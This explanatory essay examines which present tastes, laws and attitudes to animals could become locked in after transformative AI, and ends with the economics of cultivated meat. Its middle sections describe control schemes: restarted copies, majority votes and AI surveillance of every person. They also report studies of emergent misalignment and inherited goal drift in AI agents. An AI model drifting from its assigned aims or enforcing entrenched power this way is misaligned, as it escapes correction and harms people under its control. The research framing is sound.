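# Which features of the present could be locked in after transformative AI: tastes, laws, and moral attitudes to animals and nature

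## What would it mean for a feature of the present to be locked in?

In writing about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence, lock-in is an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely for some feature of the world, such as a law, a form of government, a taste or a moral attitude. Past societies tried to make such things permanent and mostly failed. Advanced AI might change that, partly because a regime could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters far more easily than that of human ones, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

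Suppose a legislature bans the sale of cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without raising and killing an animal, to protect cattle ranchers. Bans of this kind already exist, but the rest of this example is hypothetical. Some years later, the legislature hands food inspection to AI systems and instructs them to apply the law as written. The ranchers retire, their children find other work, and three hundred years later nobody remembers what the ban was for. The systems still close any workshop that grows meat from cells, and people eat slaughtered animals because that is the meat on sale. The ban lasts, though nobody set out to bind the future, because its enforcement no longer depends on whether anyone cares about it.

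The same thing could happen to the taste for meat itself, to constitutions, to the priority people give to humans over other animals, and to the wish to keep wild nature as it is.

### The kind of AI in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so an AI with a few persistent weaknesses could be transformative if it automated enough of the economy, and an AGI that never left a laboratory would not be. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and remakes the economy and politics.

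In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the most thorough study of lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Superintelligence is not important to their argument, and they think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

There is no generally accepted test for AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

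Public models do not yet fully meet the definition above. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which matters if people hope that AI will soon help to settle moral questions.

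The gaps may not last long. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the work. They forecast that, unless someone deliberately slows things down, at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They published the forecast in a hurry, but if it is right, the transition could come while the people now writing laws about meat are still working.

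### Two definitions of lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. They define this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as chance. Ordinary people know less than this observer, so they can be unsure whether a feature is already locked in.

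Suppose such an observer thinks the ban on cultivated meat has a 50% chance of still being in force in ten thousand years. The legislature then hands inspection to the AI systems, and the observer raises that estimate to 99%. The handover was a lock-in event. It would also have been one if the estimate had fallen to 1%, because lock-in is defined as a narrowing of the likely outcomes in either direction. Human extinction counts as lock-in for the same reason.

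Their second definition, of "global value lock-in", is stricter and concerns the aims of whoever holds power. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply the term to cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is.

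The smaller subset can still allow much variety. Rival powers might disagree for ever about religion, property and government while all giving animals little weight. An attitude they all share could become permanent without any of them winning. The ban in the story is nearly the reverse case, because the law persists although no powerful person has a view about cultivated meat.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses a more natural-sounding definition, under which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid it because it requires saying for whom change is impossible, which is hard to do for beings designed to dislike the change. They concede that their own definition groups a society that rashly fixes its first guess with one that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it still could.

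### Why MacAskill prefers another term

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher MacAskill responds to the objection that the effects of anything people do now, short of preventing extinction, will eventually fade. He looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently, that can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, and that predictably change how valuable we should expect the future to be. He calls this persistent path-dependence.

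The ban might meet all three conditions. It could easily have failed if it passed by only two votes, and it will last if the AI systems keep enforcing it. But it might not meet the third condition, because a ban on cultivated meat makes no difference if everyone eats beans instead of meat. The third condition also excludes features that might last forever without mattering to anyone, such as which side of the road people drive on.

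MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward name because it suggests a state from which there is no way out. In some of the cases that worry him most, powerful people shape society in a certain way and go on doing so indefinitely, even though they could change their views and alter course. The legislature in the story could likewise repeal its ban at any time. The ban is probably not locked in on Ord's wording, since repeal is easy, but it is on the definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, since repeal is very unlikely. MacAskill thinks theirs is the best definition available, but he reads it as describing a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no clear point where lock-in begins. That seems right, so arguments over whether some feature would "really" be locked in are often not worth having, because the important questions are how much the range of outcomes narrows and for how long.

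### Lasting, inevitable or merely possible

A ban on cultivated meat that lasted for forty years after the arrival of AGI and then ended would affect an enormous number of animals, but it would not be lock-in. A temporary arrangement can become a lasting one, though. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty more. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". It requires someone to keep extending the arrangement, and nobody does that for a habit or a taste unless people with power decide to protect it.

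Some features might last indefinitely whatever happens this century, so permanence alone does not show that anyone had a choice. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that most people, after thinking for long enough, might end up with fairly similar ideas about what is good to do. If such thinking always led to concern for animals, that concern would be both permanent and inevitable, however legislatures voted on meat in the 2020s. The same goes for indifference to animals.

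Whether somebody could lock in a feature of the present is a different question from whether anybody will. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly addresses the first. Its central claim is that AGI will make it feasible to build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of goals for a very long time, though it acknowledges that perhaps almost nobody would build one whose goals they could not later revise. A method that could keep a ban on cultivated meat in place for a million years could do the same for a ban on slaughterhouses, so feasibility gives no reason to expect one over the other. Estimating how likely either ban is to be locked in is much harder.

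### The animals at stake

How much any of this matters depends partly on the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or a society takes into account. Someone whose circle includes chickens and fish might see a permanent taste for meat as one of the most important facts about the future, while someone whose circle stops at humans would see it as a matter of diet. In March 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a week-long debate on whether animals will also do well if AGI turns out well for people. The forum's page for the *AGI & Animals Debate Week* lists, among the points in dispute, whether AI aligned with human values would take adequate account of animal welfare.

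Some sources count animals killed in a year, and others count animals alive at one moment. Many American meat chickens die at five to seven weeks old, so one place in a shed can account for eight or nine deaths a year, according to Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) uses United Nations figures, which count land animals individually. The number killed rose by 1.85 per cent in 2024, about twice as fast as the human population. Green Queen, a food news site, reports that 23 billion land animals are alive on factory farms at any one time, 74 per cent of the total, which implies about 31 billion in all.

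The United Nations data give fish by weight, so the number of fish has to be estimated. Faunalytics' *Wild Fishes Are Caught By The Trillions Every Year* reports estimates that researchers made by dividing the tonnage of each species by a typical body weight. Fishcount's estimates for farmed fish and crustaceans are ranges in which the top is two or three times the bottom, and they leave out animals that die during rearing.

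Wild animals are even harder to count. *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* gives a median of about 50 billion birds, but the mean of the same distribution is about 428 billion, which shows how wide the spread is. For mammals, Scientific American's *All of humanity weighs six times as much as all wild mammals* reports nearly 56 billion bats and 25 billion rodents. The website Reducing Suffering describes its broad totals as amateur estimates. The figure for soil arthropods is better supported. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined data from around 500 sites and put their uncertainty at a factor of two. Mites and springtails make up about 95 per cent of the animals in their total.

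| Animals | Rough number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 88 billion | killed in 2024 | Faunalytics |
| Farmed land animals | 31 billion | alive at once | worked out from Green Queen |
| Farmed fish | 133 billion (86–181 billion) | killed in 2022 | Fishcount |
| Farmed crustaceans | 630 billion (310–950 billion) | killed in 2022 | Fishcount |
| Wild-caught fish | 1.1–2.2 trillion | caught per year, 2000–2019 | Faunalytics |
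| Wild land vertebrates | 100 billion to 100 trillion | alive at once | Reducing Suffering |
| Wild marine vertebrates | at least 10 trillion | alive at once | Reducing Suffering |
| Soil arthropods | 10 billion billion | alive at once | Rosenberg and colleagues |

On these figures, wild land vertebrates outnumber farmed land animals by between three to one and three thousand to one. Attitudes to wild nature could therefore affect far more animals than the taste for meat does, even without counting mites and other invertebrates, which may or may not have interests.

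### Three questions for each feature

The following sections apply the same three questions to every feature to help compare unlike things. None of the works named above sets out the questions in this form.

To be locked in, a feature of the present must first survive the transition to transformative AI, and many present arrangements may not. For example, a ban on cultivated meat could be dropped in a trade deal in the third year of the transition, long before anyone has the means to make it permanent.

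Lock-in depends partly on whether someone with the power to make a feature permanent would also want to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect some groups to want the future to stay close to their ideals, and they expect a very rich society to afford stability more easily. They also think it plausible that values would settle down with little dedicated effort. A feature might then become permanent as a by-product, as the ban in the story did because somebody wanted the whole statute book enforced.

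Whether a feature is locked in depends partly on whether it would withstand later reflection and falling costs. People with more time and better arguments may stop believing the reasons for a practice, and cheap alternatives may remove the need for it. But wealth can also preserve a practice, since a rich society can afford to keep a wasteful custom that a poorer one would have to give up.

The answer to the second question can settle the third in advance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an extreme kind of institution that prevents any reasoning that might shift its values, even if this halts progress in philosophy. They prefer a kind that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If a ban on cultivated meat came up for a free vote every fifty years, people could reconsider it in light of what they had learned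 since the last vote, but they could not if it were in an unamendable constitution enforced by AI systems.

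## Why might AGI end the turnover that undid earlier values and institutions?

Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever, but none succeeded. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists reasons they failed, and his list overlaps with one in *AGI and Lock-in*. Advanced AI could remove most of the causes on both lists, though some much more easily than others.

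### What ended earlier regimes and moral codes

Rulers die, and their successors want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Death may do more to change moral attitudes than to remove dictators, because whole generations die and the next one never inherits all of their views. AGI could speed up medical research enough to stop ageing, and AI systems do not age.

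Foreign countries have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. The ban on cultivated meat could similarly lose support if everyone in a neighbouring country ate it and liked it. AGI might end this outside influence by helping to create a world government, or a country so dominant that outsiders no longer matter.

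New technology changes which values spread. Farming gathered people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism. These changes would stop at technological maturity, when no major technology is left to invent. They might stop earlier, because an invention can unseat a ruling power only if that power already has rivals fairly close to it in strength.

Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers and police join in or stand aside. If AI systems that share the regime's aims do those jobs, the rebels have nobody to win over and must defeat the regime outright.

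Regimes also fall through error and bad luck. Karnofsky notes that governments have only ever seen and controlled a little of what happens in their territory, and that climate changes or resource shortages can disrupt any society. Better monitoring and forecasting would help with both. He adds that change also happens because voters expect improvement, so most governments today do not want to keep things as they are. He thinks that wish for change could weaken once there is less left to improve.

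Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use their list, which they do not claim is complete, to show that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI. They need a separate argument to show that stability is possible.

### Storing an aim without loss

That argument assumes AGI and enough time and money to work out how to align it. The strongest version also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that, on those assumptions, the institution could pursue almost any aim for at least millions of years. This claim about feasibility leaves open how likely anyone is to try.

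The institution first has to record its purpose, which a written law does badly. Suppose that, two centuries after the ban on meat grown from animal cells, somebody sells a steak made by yeast that carries cow genes. The text does not settle whether the steak is legal, and the legislators are dead. With AGI, the legislature could have stored a mind along with the text, such as a digital copy of a legislator's brain, if the technology existed, or an AI system that had spent years questioning the legislators about odd cases.

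A stored mind is a long string of digits, and computers can preserve digits almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Each extra copy cuts the chance of an uncorrected error by a large factor. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by doing each part of a job several times on different hardware and passing on the most common result. A job of *w* operations then takes roughly *w* log *w*, which is feasible even when *w* is huge.

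Keeping copies in different places protects against accidents that destroy a whole computer. Suppose five sites each hold a copy of the stored legislator, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its copy on any given day, and the others replace a lost copy by the next day. The mind is lost only if all five sites fail on the same day, which has about a 0.04% chance of happening over a billion years. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, but a world war could destroy several sites at once. The remaining risks are therefore global catastrophe and deliberate attack. Natural catastrophes on that scale are rare, and AI systems with nuclear power could keep running through several years of darkness after an asteroid impact that would starve people.

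The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), doubts that this kind of immortality would preserve values. He points out that firms, cities and nations also outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but in practice it "consistently rots". He is right that storage is not enough. An old program usually stops being useful because everything around it has changed while its code has stayed the same, and a stored legislator could become obsolete in the same way. The institution needs systems that keep learning about the world without changing their aims.

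### Keeping AI systems to the stored aim

Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It could use AI of roughly human ability, forbid faster or cheaper rivals that nobody had aligned, and spend decades studying its own systems. It could also tolerate some inaccuracy. For example, inspectors enforcing a ban on cultivated meat could occasionally misjudge a yeast-based steak and still keep cultivated meat out of shops. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so human politics would not continue as before.

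Even a well-aligned AI inspector has to learn about new foods and new ways of hiding a workshop, and what it learns might change its aims. Error correction doesn't stop this value drift, because the computer is still working correctly. If an AI system kept its aims in a separate file, the institution could protect the file. Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that AI will be built in such separate modules, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not rely on that assumption either. Humans seem to store their values as a jumble of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and AGI might do the same.

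Current language models look more like the jumble. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models given extra training on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to prompts on other subjects between 27% and 35% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in one model, this kind of change worked through a small set of internal features that existed before the extra training. Blocking those features during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. It may therefore be possible to protect aims even if they are tangled up with everything else. But the experimenters knew which change they wanted to prevent, and an institution trying to stay stable for a thousand years would have to guard against influences it could not identify in advance.

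Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman plan for individual systems sometimes drifting from their original aims. When a hard question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system and gives it only the information it needs. It can start many copies and give each the evidence in a different order. If the verdict depends on the order, something other than the original aim is affecting it. The original can also review a summary of a more experienced system's current goals and raise the alarm if they violate a rule it treats as absolute. For routine work, the institution resets its systems often, tests them in simulated emergencies, and has other systems supervise them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that if the systems can suffer, this treatment alone might make the institution a moral catastrophe.

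Talkie, a language model trained only on English text published before 1930, is already a crude version of the restarted mind. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it judge cases such as a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support her. Talkie's verdicts varied, so they sampled its answers repeatedly and favoured the most common position. They warn that its answers do not establish what people of the time believed. A deliberately stored mind would be a far better record than old books and newspapers.

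After 121 people in the experiment had questioned Talkie and tried to predict its judgments, their average rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Descendants who can question the founders of their institutions may likewise come to think less of those founders. That would be another difficulty for an institution that needs human consent, though one run entirely by AI could ignore it.

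A restarted AI must also avoid picking up its predecessor's drift from the original goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while sending them messages that urged them to favour companies with low emissions. All the models except GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, kept to the goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued to drift the same way, and only GPT-5.1 kept to the original goal across all the tests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a newly started AI food inspector that reads its predecessor's files could inherit the mistakes in them.

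### Majority votes and shared mistakes

If drift is random, copies can outvote it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they sampled answers from a language model until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability *p*, the right answer wins with probability

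*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.9 and a lead of five votes, the probability is 99.998%, and a longer lead raises it further. The system made all the moves without error.

Voting works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each vote is right with probability *p* = 0.4, requiring a lead of ten votes produces the right answer less than 2% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often give the same wrong answers, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a test question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on the test, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

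Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend using votes only to counter drift that is effectively random, so none of this refutes them. But copies of one system have even more in common than 15 different models do, so the restarts and supervision would have to catch most of the systematic errors.

### Could a civilisation be argued out of its values?

A bad argument that convinces every copy of an AI would be especially hard to catch. Suppose a law passed to protect ranchers bans "meat grown from animal cells", and a lawyer argues that this includes ordinary beef because a cow is made of animal cells that grow. If the inspectors accept this argument, the law will abolish ranching. The original legislators would reject this argument, so a restart should solve the problem.

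Broader aims are more vulnerable to errors in reasoning. A civilisation devoted to producing happiness might replace its people with a new kind of mind that, according to its AI systems, gets twice as much happiness from the same energy. If that calculation rested on a flaw shared by all the systems, including the stored original, neither a vote among them nor a restart from the original would correct it. The civilisation would then abandon what it valued while believing it had promoted it.

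Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from such arguments. It could use weak AI systems to recognise and block troublesome ideas, and give most systems narrow jobs that don't involve ethics. When its copies could not agree, it could choose a safe, second-best option. In the extreme case, it could also halt technological progress so that it never faced a question it had not already considered.

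Stopping philosophy would be a terrible choice for the civilisation devoted to happiness, because it might never learn what happiness requires. It might also be hard to stop philosophy without stopping technology, since people often have to settle philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely. A ban on cultivated meat would lose little if philosophy stopped, because food inspectors can enforce it without moral philosophy. The objection is therefore strong against preserving a grand ideal but fairly weak against preserving a narrow rule, and several features of the present that might be locked in are narrow.

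Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because it is compatible with complete stagnation. Stability for trillions of years would require leaving Earth. They still think it is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere, and say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they cannot rule out every source of drift. If most people would reach similar values after enough reflection, many different kinds of stability would be possible only for institutions that refused to reflect.

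### Defending the institution

The last step is to keep other people from overthrowing the institution. If its own AI systems grow the food, run the power stations and command the army, nobody can harm it by going on strike. It would also have to stop others from building very destructive weapons, and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space to found a rival. It might even be able to afford the extreme measure of assigning one AI system to watch each person. Computing power roughly comparable to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect much lower prices and far more AI systems than people. The institution could prevent revolutions without abolishing elections, so the people it watches might still vote on their laws.

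All this assumes that the institution is already dominant, and Hanson thinks this assumption is the weakest part of the case for lock-in. He notes that it is easy to imagine immortal beings who go on competing. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Hanson thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that comes close to producing a takeover is one in which a single AI system improves so fast that it overtakes everyone else combined, and he has long doubted that this will happen.

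MacAskill has since offered a less extreme route. If AI makes capabilities grow faster than exponentially, a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. Karnofsky similarly suggests that a lead of a few months could be equivalent to several centuries of scientific progress. Hanson also observes that a power ruling Earth's whole civilisation would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its control would not last forever, but this does not address concerns about the first million years.

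### How ten secure years could become a million

A regime could start without all of this machinery. In MacAskill's example of "lock-in escape velocity", a world government uses 10 secure years to secure another 20, then uses those to secure another 40. If the terms keep doubling, the government would last 70 years over three terms, 10,230 over ten, and about 1.3 million over seventeen.

Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a 10% chance of falling in each term. Its chance of lasting 1.3 million years is then 0.9^17, or about 17%. If the terms never grew longer and the risk stayed at 10% a decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000. If instead the terms double and the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of never falling is about 81%. A regime can start out fragile and still have a good chance of lasting if its risk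 of falling declines quickly enough.

Rulers might begin this process without any grand plan. Since AGI could pack many wars and upheavals into a single year, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that people in power might need unusual stability just to keep their positions, or their lives, for a normal human lifespan. Once they had that stability, they could probably extend it with little extra effort. MacAskill describes a group that first secures its own power and only later starts to fix particular laws, and he suggests that even the framers of the US Constitution might turn out to have started such a process.

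Lock-in is more worrying because, as Karnofsky points out, a society that has avoided it so far can still choose it in any later year, while one that chooses it even briefly may never get to choose again.

### Lock-in without a ruler

A dominant institution needs a world government, a dictator or something close to it, but some weaker arrangements do not. MacAskill points out that a single country could have AI systems enforce its constitution at home, and that two rival countries could sign a treaty and build it into both countries' military and police AI, if each could inspect the other's systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that one country acting alone could make a promise it had no power to break, such as to retaliate against an attack even if doing so would greatly harm the country itself.

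These methods suit things that people can write down, such as laws and borders. Few dictators would write down a taste for beef or the feeling that chickens matter little. If such tastes and attitudes become permanent, the cause will more probably be the separate choices of millions of people.

One of those choices is what the next generation will prefer. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may one day be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator could use this power to create subjects who adore him, but it could have a large effect even with nobody in charge. The physicist Max Planck held that science advances when old scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, moral progress depends on each generation growing up a little different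 from the last. Parents who only want decent, normal children could end that progress by giving them preferences that match their own idea of decency.

People may also become able to edit their own minds. MacAskill imagines a zealot who makes himself incapable of doubting his religion, and thinks social pressure could lead ordinary people to do something similar with whatever views are respectable at the time. Someone who chooses to want to obey a certain teacher, and to keep wanting to, is unlikely ever to undo the change.

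Longer lives would add to the effect. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself, but long life would also slow moral change in a democracy if the voters of the 2030s were still a majority in the 2530s. Hanson's objection applies here, since people change their minds as they age. Immortality removes only one cause of change, so it would prevent much more change in combination with self-editing than on its own.

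Personal AI assistants might slow the change of values much sooner than any of this. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has an assistant that learns its user's values. Because the assistant learns from the past, it pulls the user back towards values he or she used to hold. In the simplest version, people's circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, and their values trail behind the values that would suit those circumstances by a distance of

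*v* (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*).

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast people learn from their surroundings. With the model's default settings (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), people are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. If *α* rises to 0.4, they are 100 steps behind.

In these equations, a delay does not lock values in, because they still change as fast as circumstances do and would catch up if circumstances stopped changing. But a delay could matter a great deal if people make permanent choices during the transition, before their values catch up. The delay also grows as *w* shrinks, and *w* may be very small for attitudes to animals, because a chicken cannot reward people who care about it or punish people who don't.

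### Would competition undo it?

Karnofsky names competition between societies, which arises where nobody is in charge, as the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. He calls his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and counts it among the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks competition might still end if one power gets far enough ahead, if the great powers agree to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill emphasises this last possibility, which he calls defence-dominance. If nobody can take a star system by force, whoever settles it first can keep it and preserve the customs they brought. Technological maturity would help make this arrangement permanent, because nobody would invent a new weapon that could upset it.

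If competition continues, it may favour some values over others. Karnofsky describes a galaxy that fills up with the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings because they outgrow everyone else. Hanson treats this as a second route to stable values, separate from a takeover, and criticises MacAskill for conflating the two. This route would be a poor way to preserve present values, since the winning values might be ones that nobody holds today.

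Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a reason why this selection might be weak. If AI systems can pursue any final goal with equal skill, a society that loves beef can have engineers and generals as good as those of a society that lives on beans. But the first society would still have to use land and feed for cattle. Competition would therefore select more strongly against tastes that need a lot of resources than against attitudes that need none, and indifference to animals needs very few.

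MacAskill, in the passages Hanson quotes from his book, proposes a long period of reflection before anyone does anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to keep any single country from becoming too populous, and warns that if nobody intervened, the ideologies that produced the greatest military power would suppress all the others. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to enforce those rules could also fix its own values in place. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under open competition, because many people already believe they know which values are best and would welcome the chance to protect them.

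## Could the taste for meat outlast cheap substitutes?

A permanent love of beef's flavour need not harm animals if cultivated beef becomes identical to beef from slaughtered cattle, because people could eat it without killing any. The preference that matters is for meat from an animal over the same meat grown in a tank. People who love beef have rarely needed to consider whether they have that preference, because all beef came from slaughtered cattle.

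### How companies grow meat from cells

A company takes a small sample of cells from an animal and selects a type that will keep dividing. The cells multiply in a steel vessel called a bioreactor. They float in a liquid medium that supplies nutrients and growth factors, which are proteins that trigger cell division. The company has to keep germs out and remove waste before it poisons the cells. This is nearly enough to make mince, but a steak also needs a scaffold, a structure on which cells can line up and turn into muscle and fat.

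*AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, reviews the obstacles to cultivated meat as of April 2026. The medium in which the cells grow used to contain serum from the blood of unborn calves, which was expensive and made the product depend on slaughter. At least six companies now have approval for products made without the serum.

The growth medium accounts for between 55% and 95% of the running costs of making cultivated meat. A widely cited 2021 analysis by David Humbird estimated that production would cost $37 a kilogram, even for a large industry. Since then companies have announced much cheaper media. Meatly, which makes pet food, says it pays 22 pence a litre, and Clever Carnivore says it pays 7 US cents. Most of these figures come from firms that need investors, and a price per litre doesn't show what the meat costs unless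 we also know how many litres go into a kilogram.

In large tanks, oxygen and nutrients spread unevenly, and the stirring needed to even them out can damage the cells. One analysis that Moulange and McAuliffe cite estimates that growing 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's current bioreactor capacity, unless productivity improves. The equipment is getting cheaper, though. Meatly has tested a 320-litre bioreactor that cost £12,500, when a price of £250,000 would not be unusual.

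Meanwhile, investment fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025. Believer Meats won approval in the United States and built a plant that could produce 12,000 tonnes a year, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

AI has helped cultivated meat companies in a few ways. Multus, which develops growth media, uses machine learning to choose which recipes to test. Hoxton Farms has a model that estimates the number of cells in a culture from images of undyed cells. Gourmey and its partner DeepLife simulate bird cells so that they can run fewer experiments. But Moulange and McAuliffe found no published case of a cultivated meat company using AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins, and little evidence that AI caused the fall in costs. They think the main constraint is a lack of data, since companies keep their recipes and results secret. They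 also see no obvious way for AI to make people like the idea of cultivated meat.

Their projections cover about five years and assume transformative AI does not arrive in that time. AGI could presumably run the missing experiments, but the cells would still take days to grow.

### The case that AGI ends animal farming

A cow uses most of its feed to keep warm, walk around and grow parts that nobody eats. Muscle cells grown in a tank don't use feed to move around or build a skeleton. If AGI solves the engineering and robots do the work, feed will be the main remaining cost of both kinds of meat, and cultured meat should need less of it.

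How much feed an animal wastes depends on the species. The usual measure is the feed conversion ratio, the kilograms of feed that go into each kilogram of product. The Institute of Food Technologists cites an estimate of 25 for beef. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives a ratio of under 2 for shrimp and infers that shrimp waste very little and that cultivated shrimp might never compete on cost.

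The ratio of feed to live weight makes meat production look more efficient than it is, because feed is dry and flesh is mostly water. A meat chicken eats about 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of live weight. That feed contains roughly 400 grams of protein, while the kilogram of chicken yields about 650 grams of edible meat, of which perhaps 130 grams are protein. About two-thirds of the protein is therefore lost. The same correction applies to shrimp, which also have heads and shells that most people don't eat.

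A tank could use feed more efficiently than even the most efficient animals. On these figures, however, it would be at most about three times as efficient as a chicken on protein, and the need for electricity, purified ingredients and sterile vessels might cancel out that advantage. The potential advantage over beef is much larger, so cheap substitutes would threaten cattle farming first. That would spare fewer animals than replacing the same amount of chicken or shrimp, because a cow provides far more meat than either.

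AGI would make animal farming cheaper too. Breeders would understand animal genetics better, and robots would build and run the sheds. Cargill, a large meat company, already uses computer vision to spot meat left on the bone. Moulange and McAuliffe suspect that AI helps cultivated meat more, because cultivated meat has more unsolved problems, but they say they cannot prove it.

### When nobody notices the price

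The essay's better argument is that the difference in cost may stop mattering. A millionaire who could buy a year's supply of animal meat for $10, or of cultivated meat for $10.25, would buy whichever he preferred. If AGI makes most people that rich and both kinds of meat that cheap, preference will decide which they buy, and according to the essay there is no evidence that people prefer cultivated meat.

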